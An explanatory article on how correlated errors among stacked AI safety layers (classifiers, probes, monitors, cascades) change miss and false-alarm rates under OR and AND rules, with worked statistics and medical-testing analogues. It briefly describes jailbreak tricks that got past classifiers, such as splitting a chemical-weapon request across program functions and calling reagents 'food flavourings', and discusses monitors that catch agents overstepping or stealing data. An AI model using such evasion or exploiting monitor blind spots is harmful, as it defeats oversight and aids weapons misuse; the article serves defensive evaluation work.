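# Correlation between stacked AI safety layers: when it helps and when it hurts

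## What are safety layers, and what does it mean for a stack of them to fail?

A safety layer is a component that examines what a user asks of an AI system, or what the system does in response, and gives a verdict on it. Some layers are classifiers, which are small models that only sort text into allowed and disallowed. Others are monitors, filters, fixed rule sets or human reviewers. A stack consists of several layers and the rule that combines their verdicts. Companies that offer large language models to the public run several layers at once because every layer lets something through. This practice, called defence in depth, is older than AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) traces it through nuclear power and computer security and recommends it to AI developers.

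The usual argument for stacking safety layers is that their failure rates multiply, so two layers that each let through a tenth of dangerous requests should together let through a hundredth. The actual rate depends on how often both layers fail on the same request. How that overlap affects the whole system depends on how the stack combines the layers' verdicts and which kind of failure is counted.

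### The layers around a deployed model

| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation, from inside the model itself | Decline, or answer only the safe part |
| Input classifier | The user's prompt | Block the prompt or send it to a weaker model |
| Output classifier | The answer, as the model writes it | Stop the answer partway |
| Monitor | A whole exchange or long task, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Block, pause or end the conversation, or alert a human |
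| Human review | Conversations and accounts that automated layers have singled out | Confirm or overturn the automated verdict |
| Account action | A user's record over many conversations | Restrict, suspend or ban the account |

Trained refusals come first in the table because the developer builds them in before any request arrives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, also treats training as the first line of defence, and it describes separate input and output monitors as standard for the most capable models. Once a request arrives, though, an input classifier can act before the model writes anything.

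The boundaries between the rows vary by company. Anthropic's first system of this kind paired an input classifier with an output classifier that had access only to the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then checks the answer in the context of the prompt. It also added probes, classifiers that need very little compute and work on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each word) instead of on text. OpenAI uses activation classifiers too. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it released in September 2026, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful.

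Later layers have more information, but they may act too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by the model that its user did not ask for, runs alongside the model's work, and OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Account action is slower still. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

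Many verdicts lead to something milder than a refusal. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, one listed response to a classifier's flag is to add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the answer away from harm. When counting failures, it is simplest to treat a case as blocked whenever the stack withholds what the user asked for, by whatever means.

### Two ways to fail

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case that a layer or stack lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that a layer or stack flags or blocks.

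When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Even a request to explain a raised value in a blood test went to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this as a deliberate tradeoff, made because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The stack produced many false alarms, which affected patients, students and doctors. A revision of the classifier in August 2026 cut such diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

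Suppose someone wants instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They split the question across the functions of a computer program, ask the model to piece it together, and tell it to call the reagents "food flavourings". Cunningham and colleagues report that testers used both tricks to get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The input classifier checked what looked like a harmless program, and the output classifier checked what looked like a harmless text about flavourings. If the model also complies, all three layers have failed.

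A single stack makes both errors, and a change that reduces one often increases the other. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra on requests it had sorted in advance into those a system should refuse and those it should allow. OpenAI reports a miss rate of 17.1% on the first group and a false-alarm rate of 4.7% on the second. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 33.8% and 1%, so the newer system had about half the misses but almost five times the false alarms. SecureBio noted when it tested the earlier model that answers which are not refusals differ a good deal in how risky they are, so the 17.1% is not a rate of disasters.

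It also matters whether a case is a single prompt, an exchange, or a campaign that lasts for weeks. OpenAI worries less about one response slipping past one layer than about sustained help, because it thinks someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated troubleshooting over many steps. Below, a case is one exchange unless otherwise stated.

### The OR rule and the AND rule

A stack needs a rule for combining its layers' verdicts into one decision. Under the OR rule, the stack blocks a case if any layer flags it, and under the AND rule, only if every layer does.

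Anthropic's original pair of classifiers followed the OR rule, since either could stop an exchange alone. The company's later design contains an AND rule. A first classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. The system refuses only if the second classifier also flags the exchange. This arrangement, in which a later layer receives only what an earlier one flagged, is called a cascade.

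| | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| The stack blocks a case when | any layer flags it | every layer flags it |
| The stack lets a case through when | every layer passes it | any layer passes it |
| A miss requires | every layer to miss | one layer to miss |
| A false alarm requires | one layer to err | every layer to err |
| Other names | 1-out-of-n, parallel testing | n-out-of-n, serial testing |

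Both definitions describe when a case is blocked. An author who instead describes when a case gets through will call the OR rule conjunctive, because a request must pass every layer. "Series" and "parallel" swap in the same way. A doctor who orders two tests and acts if either is positive is testing in parallel, but an engineer who draws the same arrangement as a row of gates, any one of which can stop a traveller, will say the gates are in series. The safest way to read an unfamiliar text is to ignore the label and check what has to happen for a case to be blocked.

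The OR rule is the natural choice for someone who most wants to avoid misses, but each layer added to catch dangerous requests may also block innocent ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of classifiers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. That was a good tradeoff, but a weaker classifier can produce a much worse one. In an experiment in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI classifier screened both the prompts and the answers of a Llama model that was already trained to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals rose markedly on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, yet an automated attack that keeps rewriting its prompts still succeeded more than half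 the time.

### The multiplication argument and the Swiss cheese

If a stack under the OR rule receives a thousand dangerous requests and the first layer misses 10% of them, a hundred remain. If the second layer misses 10% of those, ten requests get past both layers, so the stack's miss rate is 1%.

Adding layers can make it much less likely that the whole stack fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and harm occurs only when all of them fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion.

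The weak point is the second use of "10%". Each layer's solo rate, the error rate it shows when measured alone, comes from the full range of dangerous requests, but the argument applies the second layer's rate to only the hundred requests that got past the first. This is valid only if the layers err independently, meaning that the second layer misses the same share of the requests the first one missed as of those it caught. Dung and Mai state this assumption explicitly and also give the opposite extreme. If the ten techniques always fail together, the chance of failure stays at 10%, and nine of them add nothing.

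Most people picture safety layers using a model from the psychologist James Reason. Reason (2000) wrote in *Human error* that high-technology systems have many defensive layers, some engineered and others made up of people or procedures. Ideally each layer would be intact, but in practice they resemble slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident normally happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. This is easy to read as a description of chance, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of the metaphor in health care, paraphrases it that way, with holes that open and close at random and a hazard that reaches the patient when they happen to align. That reading leads directly to multiplying the layers' failure probabilities to get the probability that the whole stack fails.

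Reason himself, however, wrote in the same article that "far from being random, mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns". He traced many holes to "latent conditions", such as understaffing, poor equipment or a flawed design, which can go unnoticed for years. One such condition can weaken several slices together. Reason also cites Chernobyl, where the operators switched off one safety system after another.

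A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several layers. Ee and colleagues give the example of an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the last, a low-voltage switch, held. Multiplying four separate failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger, because three of the mechanisms depended on the aircraft staying in one piece.

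Nuclear engineers therefore treat independence as something to build. The US regulator's definition of defence in depth, which Ee and colleagues quote, calls for "creating multiple independent and redundant layers". OpenAI tries to do this by training its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers, which it says is meant "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the layers' errors are independent. The only way to find out is to count the cases each layer gets wrong and the cases they get wrong together.

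### Counting errors together

In this invented example, an evaluator runs two layers, A and B, on the same 1,000 harmful cases, and each layer misses 100 of them. The figures in brackets are the counts we would expect if the layers failed independently.

| 1,000 harmful cases | B misses | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 40 (10) | 60 (90) |
| **A catches** | 60 (90) | 840 (810) |

B misses 10% of all the cases but 40% of those that A missed. The errors are correlated, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other more likely. The evaluator then runs the same test on 10,000 harmless cases, and each layer wrongly flags 100 of them.

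| 10,000 harmless cases | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 30 (1) | 70 (99) |
| **A passes** | 70 (99) | 9,830 (9,801) |

Here too, the layers err together more often than they would by chance. Under the OR rule, this overlap raises misses from 10 to 40 and lowers false alarms from 199 to 170.

The evaluator has to keep the two tables separate. If all 11,000 cases were pooled, the verdicts of A and B would agree closely simply because both layers usually flag harmful cases and pass harmless ones. The correlation that matters is between their mistakes, and it can differ between harmful and harmless cases. Two layers can miss many of the same dangerous requests while wrongly flagging quite different people.

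Measuring each layer's failure rate separately doesn't show how often both fail on the same prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the Sol model on its own answered 5.7% of severe biology prompts unsafely, and that the separate monitoring system missed 5.2% of the biology cases in a deliberately hard test set. Multiplying the two rates, which OpenAI does not do, would give about 0.3%. But even if both rates had come from the same prompts, the share that got past both the model's refusals and the monitor could be anywhere from zero to 5.2%.

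## Why does the same correlation reduce one kind of error and increase the other?

When the errors of two layers overlap more, both layers fail together on more cases and only one fails on fewer. Overlap therefore increases errors that require both layers to fail and reduces errors that require only one to fail. The result is more misses and fewer false alarms under the OR rule, and the reverse under the AND rule.

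This can happen without either layer becoming more or less accurate. In the invented test of layers A and B, each layer missed 100 harmful cases throughout, but more overlap between their misses raised the number that both missed from 10 to 40 and cut the number that only one missed from 180 to 120.

### The joint error rate

Let p₁ be the share of cases on which A errs and p₂ the share on which B errs. The cases are either all harmful, so that an error is a miss, or all harmless, so that an error is a false alarm. Each layer scores 1 on a case if it errs and 0 if it doesn't, so A's average score is p₁ and B's is p₂. The product of the two scores on a case is 1 only if both layers err, so the average product across cases is the joint error rate, P(both err).

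The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is

covariance = P(both err) − p₁p₂

which is the share of cases that defeat both layers beyond what chance would produce. For the harmful cases in the invented test, it is 4% − 1%, or three percentage points.

A covariance is hard to compare between pairs of layers, because it depends on how often they err. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two scores turns it into a correlation. A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

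phi = (P(both err) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

and, rearranging,

**P(both err) = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))**

The multiplication argument uses only the first term. For A and B, phi is one third on the harmful cases and about 0.29 on the harmless ones.

The rate at which at least one layer errs follows by counting. Adding p₁ and p₂ counts every case that defeats both layers twice, so we subtract those cases once:

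**P(at least one errs) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both err)**

The joint rate is subtracted here, so when correlation raises the share of cases on which both layers err, it lowers the share on which at least one errs by the same amount.

### Two rules and two errors

Each combination of rule and error uses one of the two formulas.

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **OR rule** | Both layers must err. Positive correlation **raises** the rate. | One error is enough. Positive correlation **lowers** the rate. |
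| **AND rule** | One error is enough. Positive correlation **lowers** the rate. | Both layers must err. Positive correlation **raises** the rate. |

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 5% of harmless ones. If their errors have a phi correlation of 0.5, both layers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of harmful cases, and both flag 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, of harmless ones. At least one layer misses 20% − 5.5%, or 14.5%, of harmful cases, and at least one flags 10% − 2.6%, or about 7.4%, of harmless ones.

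| Overlap of errors | OR: misses | OR: false alarms | AND: misses | AND: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Chance (phi 0) | 1% | 9.75% | 19% | 0.25% |
| Phi 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Full (phi 1) | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

For simplicity, the table uses the same phi for harmful and harmless cases.

In the bottom row, the layers always err together, so B never changes the verdict and both rules give the error rates of one layer on its own. Otherwise, B prevents some misses but adds false alarms under the OR rule, and does the reverse under the AND rule. Correlation shrinks both effects under either rule.

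The OR and AND rules leave B to decide different cases. At a phi of 0.5, B misses 55% of the harmful cases that A missed but only 5% of those that A caught, which averages out to its solo rate of 10%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in medicine, where the second of two positively dependent tests is more sensitive among people the first flagged and less sensitive among people it cleared. Under the OR rule, A has already blocked everything it caught, so B matters only for the cases A missed, and it misses 55% of those. Under the AND rule, the cases A missed get through whatever B does, so B matters only for the cases A caught, of which it misses 5%.

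False alarms work the same way. In a cascade, the later layer, B, is often there to clear the earlier layer's false alarms. If the errors were independent, B would clear 95% of them. At a phi of 0.5, it clears only 47.5%.

So whether correlation helps overall depends on how many cases of each kind arrive and how bad each error is. If the stack in the example uses the OR rule and receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, raising phi from 0 to 0.5 blocks 23,750 fewer harmless requests but lets through four or five more harmful ones. Most people would call that an improvement if the harmful requests were for spam, but the extra misses would far outweigh the benefit if they were for help with a biological weapon.

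### Why the product suffers more than the sum

Correlation changes the two rules' miss rates by the same number of percentage points, but in opposite directions. At a phi of 0.5, the OR rule's miss rate rises 4.5 points, from 1% to 5.5%, and the AND rule's falls 4.5 points, from 19% to 14.5%. Because the OR rule started so low, its misses become five and a half times as common, while the AND rule's fall by only about a quarter. The same phi makes the AND rule's false alarms more than ten times as common and cuts the OR rule's by about a quarter.

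For two layers with the same solo rate p, the true joint rate is larger than the product by a factor of

1 + phi × (1 − p)/p

This factor grows as the layers get better. With a phi of only 0.1, the joint miss rate is 1.9 times the product if each layer misses 10% of harmful cases, about 11 times if each misses 1%, and about 100 times if each misses 0.1%. Better layers still give a better stack, since the joint miss rate in these three examples falls from 1.9% to about 0.1% and then to about 0.01%. It just falls much more slowly than multiplication would suggest. (There is no guarantee that phi would stay at 0.1 as the layers improved, either.)

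Correlation has much less effect on the rate at which at least one layer errs. With two layers, that rate is at least the higher of the two solo rates and at most their sum, so an estimate that assumes independence is at most twice the true rate. If the correlation is positive, the estimate is too high, which is less dangerous than being too low.

A developer who assumes independence under the OR rule will therefore tend to overestimate false alarms by a modest factor and underestimate misses by a factor that could be very large. The argument for stacking that multiplies the layers' miss rates relies on the second estimate, which is more sensitive to the independence assumption.

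### What the solo rates can establish

Evaluators often know only the solo rates, perhaps because different teams tested the layers on different cases. Those rates still put limits on the joint rate. Both layers can't err on more cases than the better one errs on. And if the two rates add up to more than 100%, the errors have to overlap by at least the excess. So

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both err) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

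Mathematicians call these limits the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) apply them to combinations of medical tests and note that the solo rates alone can't give tighter limits. In the 10%/5% example, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the joint false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 5%.

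The lower limit matters only for weak layers. Böttcher and colleagues report that some rapid COVID-19 tests detected as few as 28.6% of infected people without symptoms. Two tests that poor would both miss at least 42.8% of those people, however different their designs. For two layers that each miss a tenth of harmful cases, the lower limit is zero.

The upper limit is more useful. Under the OR rule, the joint miss rate is at most that of the best layer, so adding a layer can never increase the stack's misses. For the same reason, adding a layer under the AND rule can never increase false alarms. A developer who wants an upper limit that holds under any correlation can quote the best layer's solo rate, provided that rate was measured on the kind of cases the stack will face.

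A COVID-19 example shows how wide the limits can be. Pokharel and colleagues modelled 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected. Everyone took a rapid test that missed 30% of infections and falsely flagged 3% of uninfected people. Those who tested positive then took a laboratory test that missed 10% of infections and falsely flagged 2% of uninfected people. Only people who tested positive on both counted as infected. This cascade gives the same verdicts as running both tests on everyone under the AND rule, but it needs 16,400 laboratory tests instead of 100,000.

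The model assumed that the tests' errors were independent and estimated 48 false positives and 7,400 missed infections. The tests' individual error rates are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 1,600 false positives and from 6,000 to 8,000 missed infections. The estimate of 48, which came from multiplying error rates, could therefore be more than thirty times too low, while the estimate of 7,400 is off by at most 1,400. Pokharel and colleagues state the assumption openly, and their web tool lets users specify a dependence between the tests.

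### Why phi may not reach 1

For phi to equal 1, two layers must err on exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one errs more often than the other. The most they can overlap is for all of the better layer's errors to be among the weaker layer's. If p₁ is the smaller rate, putting this overlap into the identity gives

largest possible phi = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

If A misses 1% of harmful cases and B misses 10%, phi can't exceed 0.30. At that value, B misses every case A misses, so adding B to an OR stack with A prevents no misses, even though 0.30 sounds like a mild correlation.

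Phi also has a lower limit, which is about −0.11 for two layers that each miss 10%. At that value, no case gets past both layers. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give the corresponding limits for the covariance and use the upper one to restrict their estimates, because otherwise the model could assign a negative probability to some combination of results.

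Phi is still the right quantity for the identity, but alone it is a poor summary of how bad the overlap is. Evaluators who publish phi should also publish the joint count.

### Three or more layers

With two layers, the solo rates and phi determine everything. With three, they don't, even if we know phi for every pair.

Suppose three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful cases, and each pair has exactly 10 misses in common. Phi is then 0 for every pair. Multiplying the three miss rates gives an estimate of one case that all three layers miss. But with the same pairwise figures, the true number could be anywhere from zero to ten. It is ten if every case missed by two layers is also missed by the third. An evaluator who checked each pair and found no correlation could therefore still underestimate the stack's misses tenfold.

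Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, give a formula for three tests that makes the gap visible. Written for errors, it is

P(all three err) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁c₂₃ + p₂c₁₃ + p₃c₁₂ + c₁₂₃

where c₂₃ is the covariance of the errors of layers 2 and 3, and so on. The last term, c₁₂₃, is a three-way covariance, and no measurement on pairs can supply it. If the three layers each miss 10% and every pair has a phi of 0.5, the first four terms add up to 1.45%. Depending on c₁₂₃, the true rate can be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. Multiplying the solo rates would have given 0.1%.

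This problem grows quickly as layers are added. A full description of how five layers err together needs 31 separate numbers, and the five solo rates and ten pairwise correlations supply only 15. It is easier to run all the layers on the same cases and count the cases on which every layer fails.

The general limits apply to any number of layers, but adding similar layers doesn't lower the upper limit. With ten layers that each miss 10%, the upper limit is still 10%, the extreme case that Dung and Mai describe.

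Correlation also has a larger effect on the total false alarm rate when there are many layers. If ten layers under the OR rule each flag 5% of harmless cases, the stack blocks about 40% of them when the flags are independent and 5% when they fully overlap. For a company with many classifiers and mostly innocent users, correlated false alarms could be the reason the product is usable.

### The same result in medical testing

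Medical statisticians worked this out long ago, though they usually count successes where engineers count failures. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, or 100% minus its miss rate. Its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, or 100% minus its false-alarm rate. Phi is the same whether one counts successes or failures, because two tests that err together are also right together.

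*Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) identified the two harmful cells of the table. Positive dependence in sensitivity lowers the sensitivity of parallel testing (the OR rule), and positive dependence in specificity lowers the specificity of serial testing (the AND rule). The paper illustrated this with published data on diseases of pigs and cattle. A companion paper, *Log-linear and logistic modeling of dependence among diagnostic tests* (2000), describes the dependence between blood tests for these diseases as moderate to high in sensitivity and sometimes present in specificity.

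Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, cover all four cells and give a real example of adults with bowel symptoms who had taken the same test for blood in the stool twice. The first test alone missed 10% of cancers and falsely flagged 9.9% of patients without cancer. From these rates, they calculated how often a repeat test under the OR rule would lead to each error at different correlations. As phi rose from 0 to 0.75, predicted misses rose from 1% to 7.8%, and predicted false alarms fell from 18.9% to 12.2%.

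The actual results followed the same pattern. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, the first test wrongly flagged 129 and the repeat 111. If these errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have been flagged both times, but 63 were. As a result, the OR rule produced 177 false alarms instead of the 229 expected under independence, and the AND rule produced 63 instead of 11.

Among the patients with cancer, the repeat test didn't help. The first test missed one of the ten cancers, and the repeat missed that one and another. Fanshawe and colleagues report a phi of 0.667 for these patients, the highest value possible when one test misses 10% of cancers and the other misses 20%. The OR rule added 48 false alarms and found no further cancers.

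But ten patients is a very small sample. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for errors in the cancer records, their estimate of phi for patients with cancer fell to 0.56, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.93. For patients without cancer, the range was only 0.40 to 0.56. Repeating an identical test is close to the worst case for overlap, so these figures are weak evidence about tests of different kinds.

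Mathevon and colleagues tested sheep for a chronic gut infection, using two blood tests for antibodies and one test for the bacterium's DNA in faeces. The blood tests each detected about 18% of infected sheep, mostly the same ones (phi about 0.74). By the identity, combining them under the OR rule would raise detection only to about 21%, compared with 32% if their misses were independent. The DNA test detected 47.5%, and its misses showed no clear correlation with those of the blood tests. Adding one blood test to it raised detection to about 57%, almost exactly the figure expected under independence, while specificity fell from 99% to about 94%. All these figures are estimates from a statistical model, because nobody knew for certain which sheep were infected.

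Böttcher and colleagues measured dependence between nine COVID-19 antibody tests, which form 36 pairs. On infected samples, both tests in a pair were positive 1.42 times as often, on average, as they would be if they were independent. If two tests each detect 60% of infections, a factor of 1.42 means that both miss about 31% of infections, nearly twice the 16% expected under independence.

On uninfected samples, the corresponding factor was 0.99. This factor is based on how often both tests were correctly negative, which hardly changes with overlap when false alarms are rare, so a value near 1 doesn't show that the false alarms were independent. For two tests that each clear 98% of uninfected samples, the factor would be only 1.02 even if they wrongly flagged exactly the same samples. A measure based on correct verdicts can hide a strong correlation between rare errors, and AI developers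 who report how often their layers agree would have the same problem.

### Pairs of intrusion detectors

Computer security offers an example closer to AI safety layers, because the harmful cases are deliberate attacks. *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems* (Algaith, Elia and colleagues, 2017) examined nine configurations of four tools that watch for attacks on websites. The attacks were SQL injections, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. The study tested all 36 possible pairs of configurations on three web applications under both rules, which it called 1-out-of-2 (OR) and 2-out-of-2 (AND).

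| | Sensitivity (attacks detected) | Specificity (harmless traffic passed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-2 (OR) | about 60% higher | about 10% lower |
| 2-out-of-2 (AND) | about 60% lower | about 10% higher |

These are average changes relative to single systems. A typical system detected about a third of the attacks, so the 60% gain is roughly 20 percentage points.

The figures in the two rows match for an arithmetical reason. The share of attacks that at least one system detects and the share that both detect always add up to the sum of the two solo rates. Averaged over all pairs, the AND rule therefore loses as much sensitivity relative to single systems as the OR rule gains. Correlation affects the size of that change. The solo rates in the paper imply that independent systems would have gained about 70% in sensitivity under the OR rule. The actual gain was about 60%, which suggests that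 the systems tended to detect the same attacks, though not overwhelmingly so. The same overlap made the loss under the AND rule smaller than it would have been with independent systems.

Algaith and colleagues also compared pairs of the same type with pairs of different types, such as one system that watches network traffic and one that watches database queries. The mixed pairs did better under both rules. On one application, for example, adding a network monitor with custom rules to a database monitor considerably increased detection without adding false alarms.

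This is weaker support than it seems for the idea that layers should work in different ways. Ten of the 16 same-type pairs were one tool at two sensitivity thresholds, and another was one tool with two sets of rules. If a tool flags everything above a threshold, the higher threshold flags only what the lower one already does, so combining them with the OR rule adds nothing to the lower threshold alone. The comparison is therefore mostly between two different tools and one tool used twice. Only five same-type pairs combined different tools, too few to show how much the type itself matters.

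The data set is also old and narrow. It dates from 2010, a tool generated the attacks, and the harmless traffic included fewer than 100 actions per application. Most configurations raised no false alarms on most applications, so the study provides little evidence about how false alarms overlap when they are rare.

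## Which stages of an AI safety pipeline are disjunctive, and which are conjunctive?

Two stages stand in an OR relation if, when one passes a harmful case, the other can still get it blocked. Otherwise, they stand in an AND relation. A developer should want layers in an OR relation to miss different cases and raise their false alarms on the same ones, and layers in an AND relation to do the reverse.

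By this test, Anthropic's original input and output classifiers are in an OR relation with each other and with the model's trained refusals, since the model can decline a request that neither classifier flags. The stages of a cascade are in an AND relation, because a case that the first stage clears never reaches the second.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio came close to running this test on a real system in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which compares versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. An early version without the biology classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. The model's refusals and the classifiers were therefore in an OR relation, and the classifiers blocked requests the model would have answered. Testing only the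 full system would have produced a perfect score without revealing that the model's own refusals contributed almost nothing on this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

The test is harder to apply when a layer can return a third verdict besides "pass" and "block". In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied layers that check an AI agent's actions before they run and can also answer "review", which sends the action to a human. One AI judge gave that answer on 47 of 560 actions that should have been blocked. Yang looked at three stacks that each combined this judge with two other layers under the OR rule. If "review" counts as a catch, each stack missed 5 of the 560 actions. If it counts as a miss, they missed between 19 and 25. The right count depends on what the human does,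 because escalation is an AND relation in which the layer must flag the action and the human must then stop it.

### Why cost favours cascades

Almost everything that people send to a public AI model is harmless, so a developer who wants to save money on checking it has to release most of it after a cheap check alone. No later layer can catch what the cheap check missed, so saving money this way creates an AND relation, in which harmful content is stopped only if the cheap check and a later layer both flag it.

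Suppose a lightweight screen flags 10% of traffic. If a stronger classifier checks only what the screen flagged, it runs on 10% of the traffic. The developer could instead block whatever the screen flags and send the rest to the stronger classifier, which would be an OR relation, but the stronger classifier would then run on the other 90% and the screen would save very little compute.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images. The system's first layer used little computation to reject most of the candidates, leaving the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

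In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the screen used about a third as much compute as the second classifier and forwarded about a tenth of the traffic. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The screen accounted for about three quarters of that, so their production system replaces it with a probe, which uses almost no compute and forwards about 5.5% of traffic.

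A cascade also lets the developer tolerate many false alarms from the first stage, the screen. The screen only forwards cases, so a false alarm uses some computation but doesn't, on its own, block anyone. A later stage can correct the screen's false alarms but not its misses, so it makes sense to set the screen's threshold very low to keep misses few.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, ranging from an OR relation to something close to an AND relation. They paid people to attack each one with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack strategy as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

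| Design | Relation between classifiers | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | OR | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Only one classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | AND | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a weighted average | Mostly AND | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

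An AND relation should produce more misses than an OR relation between the same two layers, yet the cascade did better than the original pair because the layers changed along with the rule. The classifiers in the cascade see the answer together with the prompt, and Anthropic trained them from newer models. The comparison shows that a good AND stack can beat a weaker OR stack, but it can't isolate the effect of the rule. The three later designs had only one, two and five vulnerabilities found, so the differences among them could easily be chance.

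The table doesn't give miss rates, either. A vulnerability is a strategy an attacker can reuse, so one vulnerability per 198,000 queries doesn't mean the system misses one harmful request in 198,000. The paper tests each of the cascade's two classifiers alone on a fixed set of jailbreaks, with both set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. But in the cascade, the first stage flags far more than that, and the paper doesn't report its miss rate at that setting.

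The production design is only "mostly" AND because a high probe score can outweigh the second classifier. If the probe's score is below the threshold for forwarding, the exchange goes through, even if the classifier would have flagged it. Above that threshold, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Suppose it blocks when the average is above zero. A probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −2 average to 1.3, so the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier alone would have passed it. With a probe score of 1, the average would be −0.35 and the exchange would go through.

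A confident probe can block a case that the classifier would pass, but the classifier can't block a case that the probe passes, so the test gives different answers in the two directions. Correlation also affects an average differently from either rule. Averaging cancels out errors that the two scores don't share, so less correlation tends to reduce both misses and false alarms, as long as the threshold lies between the typical scores of harmful and harmless cases. Averaging doesn't help with harmful cases that the probe never forwards.

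### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a clear published example of an AND relation. The agent can run commands on a user's computer, and it used to ask for approval before most of them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages that run on the same model with almost the same prompt. The first is told to "err on the side of blocking" and gives an immediate yes or no. If it flags an action, the second reasons at length before deciding, so the classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

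| | Harmless actions (10,000) | Real cases of the agent overstepping (52) | Synthetic data thefts (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| | *False alarms* | *Misses* | *Misses* |
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The AND rule affects both kinds of error. The second stage cleared 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the real oversteps and 4% of the data thefts that the first stage caught. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only about nine missed actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

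Anthropic notes that a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, because the agent is told to look for a safer way to do the task. But auto mode also stops and asks the user after 20 blocked actions in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, false alarms alone would trigger this after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. This is a large difference for an agent that people leave to work for hours.

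The published figures don't include the second stage's solo rates and only partly determine them. The second stage released 10.4% of the real oversteps after the first had caught them. It might also have missed none, some or all of the 6.6% that it never saw because the first stage missed them. Its solo miss rate is therefore between 10.4% and 17%. If it is 17%, the second stage would have missed every case the first missed, so the first stage adds no misses.

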